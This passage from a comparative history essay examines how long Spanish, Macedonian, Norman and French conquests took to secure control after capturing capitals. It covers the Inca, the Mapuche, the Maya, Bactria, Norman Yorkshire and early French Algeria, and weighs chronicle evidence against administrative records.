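The case for dating the end of the conquest to 1572 is that Vilcabamba was a state, with a ruler, an army and a temple of the sun. Its rulers claimed the whole empire, and Spanish governors took the claim seriously enough to buy it from them twice. The territory was also valuable. After taking it, the Spanish founded a town there that produced silver, sugar and coca and in its best years brought the royal treasury more than 30,000 pesos.

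Few of the people whom Atahualpa had ruled lived in Vilcabamba. Regalado doubts that its rulers believed they could lead a general uprising, and reads their threats as moves in a negotiation. The nineteenth-century historian William Prescott considered the later period so unimportant that, as Gillen points out, he left Titu Cusi out of his history of the conquest and treated Manco as the last real Inca. That goes too far, since Manco's sons kept their independence for almost three decades after his death. But the figure of forty years for the Spanish conquest of Peru applies only to this remote district. For the country as a whole, a lag of about 5 to 16 years is more accurate, depending on whether obedience to rebel Spaniards counts as control.

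Toledo's resettlement gives the later date some support independent of Vilcabamba. Moving villagers into new towns takes much more authority than collecting maize from them, and the Spanish attempted it on a large scale only from 1570. A historian who requires that degree of control would date the end of the conquest to the 1570s even if Manco had died at Cusco in 1536.

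## Peoples with no capital to capture: the Mapuche and the Maya

In Peru the Spanish could hold an Inca for ransom, crown his brother and pay his nephew to move out of Vilcabamba. In southern Chile and in Yucatán they found nobody who ruled the whole region. Historians often cite these two regions as evidence for the hierarchy hypothesis, the idea that centralised societies are easier to conquer.

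### Three wars for southern Chile

Pedro de Valdivia founded Santiago in 1541, and a native attack destroyed it the same year. Museo Chileno de Arte Precolombino's *Consolidating the conquest from the central valleys to the south* describes the war that followed in central Chile. Local chiefdoms formed federations and moved crops and livestock into hill forts, which left the Spanish short of food. But some chiefs were willing to work with the Spanish, and one of them, Quilicanta, offered Valdivia 400 warriors against a rival. By 1544 Valdivia felt secure enough to march south.

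The people now known as the Mapuche lived around and beyond the Biobío River. Between 1550 and 1552 Valdivia founded Concepción and several forts and towns in their country. The Mapuche first fought him in massed battles with a strong ritual element, in which they prized single combat and conspicuous bravery. They lost 3,000 men at Andalién, according to Disi Pavlic's *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited* (2018), and the Spanish soon had about 20,000 people working in the gold mines at Quilacoya.

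In 1553 the Mapuche captured Valdivia at Tucapel, and he died in captivity. The Spanish abandoned all but one of their settlements in Mapuche territory, according to Americas Quarterly. Lautaro, a war leader who had once been Valdivia's servant, then carried the war north towards Santiago. His northern alliance ended when the Spanish defeated and killed him in 1557. They impaled another leader, Caupolicán, in 1558, but the war in the south continued.

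The Spanish rebuilt their southern towns and held them for another forty years. In December 1598 the governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, camped for the night at Curalaba without posting a sentry. Alonso González de Nájera, a soldier who reached Chile three years later, wrote that about 150 Mapuche on their way to rob supply convoys came across the camp by chance. Other accounts put their number at several hundred. The attackers killed the governor and his companions in their tents. A general uprising followed, and by 1604 the Spanish had lost seven towns, more than half of their settlements in Chile.

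The Mapuche had now killed Spain's highest official in Chile twice, and the colony survived both times because the crown could send another governor. The Mapuche likewise replaced Lautaro and Caupolicán after the Spanish killed them. Killing a leader therefore did little lasting damage to either side, although one was a centralised empire and the other had no permanent ruler.

### Horses, wheat and smaller battles

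After Andalién the Mapuche largely stopped fighting in one mass. They sent in small squadrons one after another, so fresh men replaced tired ones. They ambushed columns, besieged forts, and sometimes got inside them in disguise or hidden under loads of hay. They also built their own forts and used more and more horses. The historian José Bengoa, whose work Disi Pavlic relies on, thinks these changes were complete by the end of the sixteenth century.

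The Mapuche also changed how they farmed. The Spanish burned crops to starve them into submission, so the Mapuche planted small, scattered plots in remote valleys, kept more cattle, and replaced some of their maize with wheat, which they could harvest sooner. In *Reflections on Araucanian/Mapuche Resilience, Independence, and Ethnomorphosis in Colonial (and Present-Day) Chile*, Dillehay (2016) notes that Mapuche custom generally discouraged European goods but made an exception for horses and crops such as wheat and barley.

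Disi Pavlic argues that the new tactics worked because the Spanish could not tell fighters from civilians, which Kalyvas calls the identification problem in civil wars. Native allies had been their main source of information, but during the uprising after Curalaba most of those allies deserted or were killed by other Mapuche. Disi Pavlic adds that Spanish brutality against fighters and civilians alike turned almost all of Mapuche society against the invaders.

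The change in tactics and the loss of informers fit the timing of the outcome better than the brutality does. The Spanish had been just as brutal while they were winning, so brutality alone cannot explain the outcome. Mapuche society was also not entirely united. Dillehay estimates that groups allied with the Spanish made up about 15 per cent of the native population, and some communities changed sides repeatedly.

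### Were the Mapuche nomads?

According to Disi Pavlic, historians generally agree that the Mapuche were semi-nomadic hunter-gatherers when the Spanish arrived. If so, the war against them would resemble the one against the nomadic Chichimecas of northern Mexico, and the difficulty of catching people who were always moving might explain much of the delay.

The archaeological evidence contradicts this description. *Unraveling Island Economies through Organic Residue Analysis* (Montalvo-Cabrera, Colonese and colleagues, 2024) examines food residues in 51 pieces of pottery from Mocha Island, 35 kilometres off the coast. The pottery belongs to the El Vergel culture, whose people were ancestors of the Mapuche and grew maize, quinoa and beans. Radiocarbon dating puts one maize kernel from the island at about AD 990, more than five centuries before the Spanish came. The paper also says that more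 intensive food production in southern Chile led people to settle permanently during this period.

An island may not be typical of the mainland, but the Museo Chileno de Arte Precolombino's page *El Vergel* lists potatoes, quinoa, maize, beans and squash among the crops grown on the mainland between the Biobío and Toltén rivers. The museum's page on the later population, *Mapuche*, puts hunting and gathering first and calls the farming non-intensive. The Mapuche certainly farmed, but how much of their food came from farming remains an open question. Disi Pavlic acknowledges in a note that Bengoa considers them a settled people, and Disi Pavlic's own account of Spaniards burning their crops is hard to reconcile with a society of hunter-gatherers. At least some of the mobility that made the Mapuche hard to defeat resulted from the war.

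### The frontier on the Biobío

After losing the southern towns, the Spanish fortified the Biobío. In 1600 the crown granted Chile 82,500 pesos a year for three years, expecting this to be enough to restore Spanish rule. By 1606 it had raised the subsidy to 293,000 pesos a year, and it kept paying that sum until the end of the century. The larger subsidy was nearly ten times what Vilcabamba brought the royal treasury in its best years. According to Disi Pavlic, the money supported the only permanent army in Spanish America.

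Like the payrolls of the forts near Zacatecas, the subsidy is good evidence of the limits of Spanish control. The treaties are harder to interpret. In January 1641 the governor, the Marquis of Baides, made peace with Mapuche chiefs at the Parliament of Quillín. Dillehay reads the agreement as Spain's recognition of a sovereign Mapuche polity with its own border. Machuca Sierra and Gloël, in *El Parlamento de Quilín de 1641*, call that reading anachronistic. Some historians also date the legal frontier to an order by Philip III in 1612.

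The dispute over sovereignty matters less for measuring control than it may seem, because the crown could regard the chiefs as its vassals and still be unable to give them orders. Spanish officials held at least 25 more such parliaments between 1647 and 1803, and fighting broke out again between some of them, as in 1723. At the last one, after two and a half centuries of contact, there was still no single person who could sign for all the Mapuche, and Levaggi, in *Tratado hispano-mapuche de Negrete de 1803*, counts 239 principal chiefs on their side.

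The Arauco War is usually dated from 1536 to 1883, which suggests almost 350 years of continuous fighting. The historian Sergio Villalobos limits the real war to 1536–1655 and calls the rest largely peaceful. Trade grew across the river, with Spanish liquor and manufactured goods going south and Mapuche livestock coming north. Judged by violence alone, the conquest would therefore have ended in the seventeenth century, even though the quiet came from a frontier that both sides mostly respected and not from Mapuche obedience.

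After independence, Chile signed its own treaties with Mapuche groups, including one in 1825. From 1861 it occupied their land through military campaigns, agreements with some chiefs, and settlement. Its officials called this the "Pacification of Araucanía". Argentina attacked the Mapuche east of the Andes from 1878. Chile had finished its conquest by 1883, 333 years after Valdivia began founding towns in the south.

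### Yucatán and the last Maya kingdom

Francisco de Montejo began his conquest of northern Yucatán in 1527. The region had no overall ruler, so each Maya polity decided for itself whether to fight. Montejo's first two attempts failed, and during the second many of his soldiers left when they heard how much gold Pizarro's men were taking in Peru. His son founded Mérida in 1542, and historians usually date the end of the conquest to 1546, the year of the so-called Great Maya Revolt. Many Maya avoided the new colonial towns by fleeing into the forest or joining groups that were still independent.

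Archaeology's *The Last Maya Kingdom* (2026) attributes this resistance partly to the Maya never having been ruled by a single state, and contrasts it with the two years the Spanish needed to capture Tenochtitlan. But the two years cover only the capture of one city, while the Maya figure covers the subjugation of a whole people. The Spanish were still fighting in and around the former Aztec Empire in 1547, a year after the usual end date for the conquest of northern Yucatán.

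Division could also help the invader. Some Maya kingdoms declared allegiance to the Spanish. Pedro de Alvarado invaded the Guatemalan highlands in 1524 with about 255 Spaniards and a few hundred Mexican allies. The Kaqchikel Maya offered him help against their neighbours, the K'iche'. He entered the K'iche' capital, Q'umarkaj, and burned its lords alive. Some fighting continued until 1527.

The Itza, the Maya group that held out longest, did have a capital, Nojpetén, an island city on a lake in the forests of northern Guatemala. They also had a ruler, Ajaw Kan Ek', and a ruling council. Learn, in *Archaeology*, says that the Itza used force, alliances and diplomacy to stay independent, despite their rivalry with another Maya group, the Kowoj. In the 1690s Martín de Ursúa had a road cut through the forest towards them. His troops took Nojpetén on 13 March 1697 (Jones 1998, *The conquest of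 the last Maya kingdom*), almost 176 years after the fall of Tenochtitlan.

Taking Nojpetén did not give the Spanish control of the surrounding forests. According to the publisher's summary of *The Conquest of the Last Maya Kingdom*, fighting continued for years while the Spanish forced thousands of people into mission towns. In 1704 the Maya rebelled, came close to succeeding, and threatened the city.

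### Does decentralisation explain the delay?

The Mapuche had no single ruler for the Spanish to capture. In 1569 Governor Bravo de Saravia told the king that he had sent clerics and some Mapuche to offer pardon and good treatment. The Mapuche replied that they would eat the Spanish or drive them out. Even if one chief had accepted, he could have spoken only for his own followers.

The historian Robert Padden, whom Dillehay quotes, refines this hypothesis by arguing that the Mapuche centralised enough to resist successfully, but never so much that the Spanish could defeat their leadership and take its place. His argument implies that a society with no coordination would also have been easy to conquer. Dillehay describes a similar confederation, in which war leaders ruled by consensus and one of them often acted as the main organiser.

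The most obvious objection to the idea that decentralisation protected peoples from conquest, which Disi Pavlic raises, is that most of the tribal societies Spain attacked did not keep their independence. The peoples of central Chile are the closest comparison. The Promaucae, who lived south of Santiago, had separate chiefs and had fiercely opposed the Incas. They also formed federations against the Spanish, but they lost, and the Spanish then made the survivors fight the Mapuche. *Lonkos, Curakas and Zupais* calls the Promaucae's war one of the bloodiest in Chilean history and argues that it left almost nobody to record what the losers had done. Decentralised peoples who lost are therefore easy to overlook, which makes decentralisation look more effective than it was.

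The table gives rough dates for seven conquests. Each count starts with the first serious Spanish campaign, except for the Itza, where it starts with first contact.

| Society | One ruler or capital? | Start | Control, or end of the main fighting | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aztec Empire | Yes | 1519 | By 1547 | At most 28 |
| Inca Empire, without Vilcabamba | Yes | 1532 | Between 1537 and 1548 | 5 to 16 |
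| K'iche' kingdom | Yes | 1524 | 1527 | 3 |
| Central Chile | No | 1541 | About 1557 | About 16 |
| Northern Yucatán | No | 1527 | 1546 | 19 |
| Itza kingdom | Yes | 1525 | After 1704 | More than 179 |
| Mapuche beyond the Biobío | No | 1550 | 1883, under Chile | 333 |

In the first five rows, the conquests of societies with one ruler took between 3 and 28 years, and the other two took 16 and 19, which is within that range. Of the two longest delays, one was in a centralised kingdom and the other was among a people without a capital. Seven cases with such uncertain dates cannot rule out an effect of hierarchy, but they give little support to a large one.

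Distance is a better explanation for the Itza, who lived in thick forest between two Spanish colonies and fell soon after the Spanish built a road towards them. It also made the Mapuche war expensive, since many supplies had to come from Peru or Spain. But neither distance nor the cold and rain of southern Chile had stopped the Spanish from holding towns in Mapuche country for decades before 1598. Climate may have mattered more in the tropics, where Spanish soldiers sometimes gave up metal armour for the padded cotton that the Aztecs wore.

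The prospect of little plunder helps to explain why the conquest of Yucatán was slow, since Montejo's men could see that Peru offered more. This explanation works less well for the Mapuche, whose country had profitable gold mines. The crown spent heavily on the frontier after 1600, so it had not simply lost interest, but its aims became more modest. By the middle of the seventeenth century the army mostly defended the river and raided for slaves. The Spanish reoccupied Valdivia, on the coast south of the frontier, because the Dutch had tried to settle there.

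The Chilean conquest is a better test of these explanations than the Spanish wars are. The Mapuche still had no capital when Chile began its conquest in 1861, yet Chile took their country in 22 years. Chile had settlers ready to move in, and from 1878 Argentina was attacking on the other side of the mountains. Spain had no quick way to win because the Mapuche had no ruler to capture, but this did not protect them from an invader with the means and motive to take their land district by district.

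## Alexander in Persia and the Normans in England

Alexander of Macedon took the great cities of the Persian Empire within four months, and William of Normandy was King of England ten weeks after the Battle of Hastings. Each then spent years fighting in regions far from his first victory. Chroniclers are the main source for both conquests, but historians can check their accounts against administrative records. Clerks in Bactria left letters and supply lists, and royal commissioners in England left a survey of thousands of estates.

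### From Babylon to the Oxus

Alexander beat the Persian king, Darius III, at Gaugamela, in northern Iraq, on 1 October 331 BC. Darius escaped east. Within weeks the Persian governors of Babylon and Susa handed over their cities without a fight, and Alexander kept both men in office, with Macedonians in command of the troops. He reached Persepolis, the ceremonial capital, in January 330 and burned its palaces before he left. That summer Darius's own officers murdered him. Bessus, the governor of Bactria, in what is now northern Afghanistan, led them and declared himself king.

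Machiavelli used the Persian empire as his example of a state that is easy to hold once the invader has destroyed its ruler. The central provinces fit his claim fairly well. Cappadocia, in Anatolia, was an exception, since Alexander passed it by and its ruler stayed independent until 322 BC. Bactria and its northern neighbour, Sogdia, were a much bigger exception.

Alexander crossed the Hindu Kush in 329 BC, and Bessus fled over the river Oxus into Sogdia. Bessus's allies, among them a Sogdian lord called Spitamenes, then handed him over. Darius was dead and his successor was a prisoner, but the war continued. After Alexander began building a city on the Jaxartes, the river at the northern edge of Sogdia, the nearby towns rose against him. He retook seven of them, and about 8,000 people died at Cyropolis, the largest.

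Spitamenes meanwhile besieged the Macedonian garrison in Maracanda, now Samarkand. Alexander sent about 2,360 men to relieve it. Spitamenes and his Scythian allies, horsemen from the steppe, trapped the relief force at the river Polytimetus and killed at least 2,000, including all four commanders.

After that Alexander went to the valley himself, burned it and killed people who had taken refuge in its forts. He spent the next year dividing his army into columns, planting garrisons and storming hilltop strongholds. Spitamenes's own side killed him in 328. In 327 Alexander captured the Sogdian Rock, a mountain fortress where the nobleman Oxyartes had left his family, and married Oxyartes's daughter Roxane. Oxyartes then helped persuade another holdout to surrender, so the marriage gave Alexander a local lord whom other local lords would listen to, which he had lacked since Bessus's capture.

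When Alexander set out for India, he left 10,000 infantry and 3,500 cavalry in Bactria, according to the historian Arrian. He had also settled Greek mercenaries there, many of them against their will. In 325, after a false report that Alexander was dead, some of these settlers rebelled and set off for home. Many more did so after he died in 323, and Macedonian troops massacred them.

### Two versions of one defeat

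Arrian, a Greek who held high office under Rome, wrote more than 450 years after these events. Quintus Curtius Rufus, the other main narrator, probably wrote in the first century AD. Arrian used books, now lost, by men who had served with Alexander, and he gives two versions of the defeat at the Polytimetus River. In one, a cavalry commander tries to cross the river without telling the infantry, and the column panics. In the other, from Alexander's officer Aristobulus, the column is ambushed and its leaders argue over who should command. Pharnuches, the man in charge, was an interpreter with little experience of battle.

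Both versions blame dead subordinates. Modern writers have tended to blame Alexander, who put Pharnuches there.

The historian Frank Holt traces the whole war to the new city on the Jaxartes. In his view, it threatened the dealings between farmers and nomads that the frontier depended on and the Persian kings had mostly left alone. If he is right, Alexander caused much of the delay himself by demanding more control than those kings had. A. B. Bosworth, who compared Alexander with Cortés, put more emphasis on the killing and on the way a conqueror's admirers describe people who resist him as rebels. These readings are compatible, and Bosworth's is a good reason to distrust the word "revolt" for what happened in Sogdia in 329, when Alexander had been in the country for only a few months.

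### The clerks of Bactria

Another view of the same province comes from 48 documents, mostly letters and accounts from the court of a satrap, Akhvamazda, and his governor Bagavant. The owner's description, Khalili Collections' *Aramaic documents*, dates them from 353 to 324 BC and places them in or near Balkh, the Bactrian capital. The clerks wrote in Aramaic, the language of Persian government offices. Thirty are on leather, and the other eighteen are wooden tally sticks.

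Two of the leather documents relate to the conquest. According to the description of the published edition, *Aramaic documents from ancient Bactria (Fourth Century BCE.) from the Khalili collections*, one mentions Bessus travelling to a place called Warnu. The other is a long list of supplies from the seventh year of King Alexander. The list starts on 8 June 324 BC, according to WordDisk's *A Long List of Supplies Disbursed*.

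If 324 was Alexander's seventh year, his first was 330, when Bessus still ruled Bactria. Alexander did not reach the province until 329. The clerks there had backdated his rule by months, as Lord Roberts backdated his annexation of the Orange Free State by four days. A historian with only their calendar would see one king succeed another and find no sign of two years of war.

The introductory notes to the *Aramaic documents*, quoted in the 2012 library record, describe Persian rule giving way to a Greek administration and point out continuity in usage down to the Sasanians, a much later Persian dynasty. *New discoveries of documentary texts from Bactria* (Mairs 2016) considers texts from the region in Aramaic, Greek and Bactrian, and has "administrative continuity" in its subtitle. But the evidence from Alexander's own reign is thin, and clerks can keep using the same words and forms under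 a government that has lost half the province. The list shows that somebody around Balkh was issuing stores in the summer of 324, a year after the settlers first rebelled, but not whether any village in Sogdia sent anything to those stores.

Documents from around the Bactrian capital show that an office in Bactria was still keeping accounts in the old way. Arrian and Curtius give no hint of this and describe Bactria as a country of sieges and ambushes. Both pictures can be accurate, since much of the fighting was north of the Oxus.

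### England after Hastings

King Harold died at Hastings on 14 October 1066. Edgar Ætheling, the main remaining English claimant, submitted to William in December, and the Archbishop of York crowned William on Christmas Day.

William first tried to rule the north through northerners. He made Copsi, a local man, Earl of Northumbria in 1067, but a rival murdered Copsi after five weeks. Gospatric, who bought the earldom next, joined a rebellion in 1068. Exeter, in the south-west, also rose that year, and William had to besiege it. He then gave the north to an outsider, Robert de Comines. Rebels surrounded Robert in Durham on 28 January 1069 and killed him and his men. Later that year a Danish fleet landed, and the Danes and their English allies captured York.

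William marched north and paid the Danes to go home. The English would not meet him in battle, so he attacked their food supply. Over the winter of 1069–70, in what historians call the Harrying of the North, his soldiers split into small parties, slaughtered livestock and burned villages, crops, tools and stores between the rivers Humber and Tees.

A last group of English rebels held out on the Isle of Ely, in the eastern marshes, until William captured it in 1071. Two earls from the new ruling class, those of Hereford and East Anglia, led the next serious revolt, in 1075. As in Bactria, the conqueror's own people rebelled after most of the natives had stopped.

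William faced resistance in the north, but major risings also broke out around 1070 in the Welsh borders, Devon, Cornwall and the marshes around Ely. McClain (2017), in *Rewriting the narrative*, rejects the view that a lawless north held out against a conquest that the south had accepted. The Northumbrians had rebelled against control from southern England in 1065, a year before the Normans came, so any king based in the south would have faced some of the same resistance.

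### "And it is waste"

For Domesday Book, William's commissioners went round the country in 1086 asking who held each estate, what it contained, and what it was worth then and in 1066. Bull (2025), in *Domesday Book*, translates the entry for Southowram, in Yorkshire. Gamel had land there assessed for tax at three carucates, with enough land for two ploughs, worth 20 shillings before the conquest. A Norman, Ilbert, "has it now and it is waste".

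Domesday Book has hundreds of entries for waste land in Yorkshire. About 60 per cent of the county's holdings were waste, and two-thirds of its villages contained at least one waste manor. By the highest estimate of the losses, Yorkshire in 1086 had a quarter of the people and plough teams it had in 1066, a loss of 150,000 people and 80,000 oxen. The total value of its main lay landholders' estates had fallen from about £2,200 to £700. On one Yorkshire page in Open Domesday's *Domesday Book by page*, 11 of the 22 places have no households.

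The obvious explanation for the waste land is that William's army had destroyed it. The historian John Palmer defends this view, and the location of the waste supports it, because it clusters where the armies had been. The chronicles also support it. Symeon of Durham wrote that nobody lived between York and Durham and that the land lay uncultivated for nine years.

In McClain's account, W. E. Wightman and David Palliser suspect that "waste" often meant only that a manor was worth nothing to its lord, which could happen because he had no one there to collect the rent. The word also appears in other counties, and for some manors as they stood in 1066. Hemingbrough, in the East Riding, had land for two ploughs, and two ploughs were working it in 1086, yet its value had dropped from 40 shillings to 16. Ruined farmland does not explain the drop, because the fields were in full use. Hemingbrough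 was not itself waste, however, so it shows only that values could fall for reasons other than damage.

Northallerton is the most puzzling case. In 1066 it was a great estate of Earl Edwin, worth £80, with 66 villeins (tenant farmers) on the main manor and 116 other tenants on its outlying lands. By 1086 the king held it and all of it was waste. Count Alan of Brittany held all or part of two nearby places, Ainderby Steeple and Danby Wiske, and had put his own tenants there. They were worth 8 and 10 shillings respectively, and are among the few places in the district with evidence of a church from the late eleventh century. McClain concludes that a resident lord mattered more to a manor's recovery than any damage from the harrying. It is equally possible that Alan found tenants only for manors that were still worth taking on.

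McClain makes the same argument from churches on a larger scale. Almost half the manors in Alan's lordship, the Honour of Richmond, were wholly or partly waste, yet she identifies thirty churches there between about 1050 and 1100. East Hauxwell is one of the places with no households on the Open Domesday page, but in her list it has a church and is worth 20 shillings a year, so "no households" cannot always mean that a place was useless to its lord. The dating is the weak point, because a church dated only to between 1050 and 1100 may be older than the harrying, or may have been built a generation later, when the district had recovered.

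In the economics working paper *Doomsday to Today* (2025), Heath Milsom compares the harried districts with others that had also rebelled, such as Kent, East Anglia and the Welsh borders. He divides England into 283 modern local authorities and ranks them by value per square kilometre. The other rebel districts held roughly the same rank in 1086 as in 1066. The harried districts fell by about 100 places on average, and their share of waste manors rose by 45 percentage points more than in the comparison group.

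That comparison makes it very hard to argue that recording land as "waste" was a clerical habit unconnected with the events of 1069–70, but it does not settle what the word meant. William's soldiers killed and drove out lords as well as peasants, so a district they had ravaged would be short of both food and rent collectors. The values in the survey are ambiguous in the same way, because they also record what a lord received.

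Destruction probably began the decline, and the lack of a working lordship kept many manors on the list. Northallerton had good ploughland, which is unlikely to lie empty for sixteen years if people want to farm it.

The dispute affects the date of the conquest as well as the scale of the atrocity. If waste land was empty, William controlled Yorkshire by 1070, in the sense that many districts had nobody left to resist him. If people were living there and paying nothing, then by the test of regular taxation he still did not control much of the county twenty years after Hastings, even though no rebel army had been active for most of that time.

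### A hundred thousand dead

The chronicler Orderic Vitalis wrote that more than 100,000 people starved because of the harrying. He was born in 1075 and was writing some 55 years after the event. Historians think he used a now-lost part of a biography of the king by the king's former chaplain, William of Poitiers. The chaplain admired the king and had little reason to invent the devastation, but nobody knows whether the number came from him or from Orderic.

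Heath Milsom puts the population of Domesday England at about 1.5 million, which would make Orderic's figure of 100,000 deaths about one person in 15 across the kingdom. Another common estimate, 2.25 million, makes it about one in 22. If Yorkshire had 200,000 people in 1066, as the most severe calculation implies, and nearly all the victims lived there, half the county starved. That is conceivable in a famine, but Domesday Book gives no population for 1066, so the 200,000 is also an estimate and can't confirm Orderic's figure.

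Paul Dalton doubts that William could have ruined the north so completely. The king spent at most three months there, in winter, and most of his troops were guarding castles elsewhere. This is a stronger objection to the idea that soldiers reached every village than to the famine, because a small party could burn a village's grain in an afternoon and leave the people to starve. The famine is well attested, and refugees got as far as Evesham, more than 200 kilometres south of York. But the figure of 100,000 deaths looks like a chronicler's way of writing "a very great many", and the true number could be well below it.

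### Why England took five years

The table measures Persia from the surrender of Babylon in October 331 BC, and England from Harold's death in October 1066.

| Event | Persian Empire | England |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the old ruler | About 9 months | None |
| End of the main native resistance | About 3½ years (Sogdia, 327 BC) | About 5 years (Ely, 1071) |
| Last major revolt by the conqueror's own side | About 8 years (settlers, 323 BC) | About 9 years (the earls, 1075) |
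| Officials at work in the contested region | Under 7 years (Balkh, 324 BC) | Under 20 years (Yorkshire, 1086) |

The lag between taking the capital and gaining control was short in both conquests compared with the Spanish ones. It was slightly shorter in Persia, although the empire was about forty times the size of England. Alexander inherited working governments in most of his provinces, then took his main army to the most troublesome of the rest for two years. His generals began to divide the empire soon after he died, whereas William's descendants still ruled England a century later.

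England's small size helped William. If one garrison can control 700 square kilometres, fewer than 200 garrisons could control the whole country. But he was still short of men. At 20 soldiers for every 1,000 people, he needed 30,000 for a population of 1.5 million. Historians usually put his army at Hastings at around 7,000, or fewer than 5 per 1,000.

Castles helped the Normans hold England, because a few dozen men behind a bank and a palisade could survive among a hostile population. Richardson (2001), in *Anglo-Norman Defence Strategy in Selected English Border and Maritime Counties, 1066-1087*, describes how William and his barons grouped estates around castles. Most great landholders in England had manors scattered over many counties, but on the coasts and borders, and in Yorkshire, some received solid blocks of land, and the tenants of each block maintained its castle. Ilbert de Lacy's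 lordship of Pontefract covered more than 500 square miles. How common such lordships were is uncertain. Robin Fleming guessed that they made up about a tenth of all estates, based on only six counties. Richardson leaves open whether they resulted from a single plan by the king or from local decisions by his followers.

The men in these castles also owned the land around them. Alexander's Greek settlers wanted to go home and tried to do so twice. A Norman knight with three manors in Yorkshire had far more to lose by leaving. By 1086 Count Alan had installed at least 28 manorial lords in the Honour of Richmond, and tenants held more than 60 per cent of its land.

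William replaced the top of English society much more thoroughly than the level below. Many lesser Yorkshire landholders were still English. Alric held two carucates at Upper Hopton in 1066 and still held them in 1086, with Ilbert as his lord. Gospatric kept many of his own and his father's manors under Count Alan, and some Englishmen acquired land they had not held before. Dalton suggests that the Normans left such men in place because they needed control quickly.

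This replacement of the landholding class can explain only part of the outcome, because it largely resulted from the fighting of 1067–71. William started with English earls and removed them as they rebelled. The change does help to explain why no English rising on that scale followed. An earl with a grievance in 1075 could summon his own knights, but the English lords who might once have raised a county in revolt had lost their land, fled or died.

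Norman methods of control worked less well north of the Tees. In 1080 Northumbrians murdered Walcher, who was both their bishop and their earl, and William I sent his half-brother Odo to ravage the country again. In 1086 the Domesday commissioners questioned jurors from Cornwall to Yorkshire, but their survey has no entries for Durham or Northumberland. William's son William Rufus did not take Cumbria until 1092.

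## Algeria from the fall of Algiers to the revolt of 1871

Historians can look up the garrisons of the French conquest of Algeria in the army's own files, whereas they have to guess how many men besieged Cusco or fought at Hastings. An inventory by the Service historique de la Défense, which keeps the French military archives, lists papers from the late 1840s on the distribution of troops, contracts for sea transport, free medical care for Arabs and a year's secret spending. These records are a very good source on French actions but a much poorer one on what happened to the Algerians.

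### Three weeks to Algiers

About 34,000 French soldiers began landing near Algiers on 14 June 1830. The city was the capital of a regency that was nominally Ottoman but had long governed itself. Its ruler, the *dey*, surrendered on 5 July, by which time 415 French troops had been killed. According to Martin Kramer's *The French Decision to Invade Algeria* (2025), the dey had to abdicate and hand over the fortifications and treasury, while France promised to protect the city's inhabitants.

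France now held one city. Later that month the French commander, Marshal de Bourmont, led a small column to the inland town of Blida and had to fight hard on the way back, according to a chronology by Les Tirailleurs. He also sent detachments to the ports of Bône and Oran. Then a revolution in Paris overthrew King Charles X, who had ordered the invasion. He abdicated on 2 August, four weeks after the dey's capitulation. The detachments returned to Algiers, and in September France reduced the force. The new government had not decided whether to stay.

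### An administration shipped to Asia

The dey had governed the interior through three regional governors (*beys*) and the Arab horsemen who collected taxes for them. Turks held the senior posts. After taking Algiers, the French deported the Turks to Asia and tore up or burned the administrative registers. The political writer Alexis de Tocqueville described the results in an August 1837 letter, the *Second Letter on Algeria* (Tikhanov Library translation). He asked readers to imagine that the emperor of China had captured Paris, burned the public records unread and deported every official down to the village guards.

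The Turkish government had owned many houses in Algiers and estates in the plain. Without the title deeds the French could not tell what they had inherited, so they seized property more or less at random. They did not know which taxes the Turks had collected, and had to bring money from France or extort it. Beyond the districts they occupied, they made no attempt to govern at all. (The Americans made a similar mistake in Iraq in 2003.)

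In his letter, Tocqueville also roughly compares three regions. In the west and centre, where the Turkish officials had gone, the tribes fought one another and robbers took over the roads. In the east, Ahmed, the bey of Constantine, kept his post and a working government. The Kabyles, who lived in the mountains east of Algiers, had been almost independent of the Turks, and the dey's fall changed little for them. One would expect this pattern if the loss of the old administration caused the disorder.

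Tocqueville made the comparison without having visited Algeria, as he admits in the Tikhanov Library's *First Letter on Algeria*. Welch notes in *Out of Africa* that Tocqueville wrote the letters to launch his first election campaign. He also exaggerated how final the loss of the old system was. Heyberger points out in *Stature, nutritional availabilities and population censuses in 19th-century Algeria* that the French kept the "Arab taxes" of the Ottoman period, and that some of the Algerian notables who later helped them assess harvests had done the same job under the Turks. France recovered part of the old system, but this took ten years or more.

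The Turks had kept Algeria's *marabouts*, Muslim holy men from respected families, out of politics and war. Once the Turks were gone, the marabouts took up both. They had the standing to lead a revolt, which on Machiavelli's account nobody should have had in a state run by appointed administrators.

### Abd el-Kader's state

In 1832 tribes in the west asked an elderly marabout to lead them. He declined and proposed his son, Abd el-Kader, who was about 25. Abd el-Kader became France's most dangerous opponent, leading a state that had not existed when Algiers fell. He appointed deputies to govern provinces, collected taxes and built up a regular army.

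French generals helped Abd el-Kader to build his power. In 1834 General Desmichels signed a treaty that recognised him as ruler in the province of Oran. After war resumed, Marshal Clauzel marched into Abd el-Kader's capital, Mascara, in December 1835 with 11,000 to 13,000 men, but Abd el-Kader did not submit. General Thomas-Robert Bugeaud defeated him in battle in July 1836. In November, Clauzel tried to take Constantine from its ruler, Ahmed Bey, and failed. The French government wanted to avenge the defeat but did not have enough troops to fight both men, so Bugeaud made peace with Abd el-Kader at the river Tafna on 30 May 1837. The treaty left Abd el-Kader most of the province of Oran and added Titteri, south of Algiers.

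Tocqueville thought this was a serious error. He wanted three or four rival Arab powers, all partly dependent on France. He warned that a victory at Constantine would remove Ahmed without replacing him, and that Ahmed's tribes would then drift to Abd el-Kader. The French stormed Constantine in October 1837. His warning mostly did not come true, partly because the French had become more careful and governed much of the province through local lords, including the Mokrani family.

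War with Abd el-Kader resumed in 1839. As he lost his towns, he moved his government into a huge travelling camp, the *smala*. French cavalry captured the camp in May 1843, but he fought on for more than four years. He found refuge and support in Morocco until the French defeated the Moroccan army in August 1844 and the sultan made peace the next month. Abd el-Kader surrendered in December 1847.

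### Columns and raids

Bugeaud was governor-general from the end of 1840 until 1847. He preferred mobile columns to small fixed posts. The columns could follow a tribe into the hills and live partly off what they took. Their main method was the *razzia*, a raid on a tribe's herds, grain stores and crops. Heyberger describes the aim as starving the tribes into submission rather than beating them in battle. A tribe that submitted got French-approved chiefs and a tax assessment, supervised by the *bureaux arabes*, offices in which army officers administered the Arab population.

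Officers described the raids, or razzias, frankly. The historian Alain Ruscio, interviewed by RetroNews (2025), quotes an 1843 letter in which an officer named Montagnac wrote that any population refusing French terms must be razed, without regard to age or sex. In June 1845, in the Dahra hills, French troops lit fires at the mouth of a cave where a tribe had taken shelter and suffocated hundreds of people. A Paris newspaper printed an eyewitness account on 17 July. Ruscio considers the raids far deadlier than the cave killings or the battles, because people who lost their food in them later died of hunger and disease.

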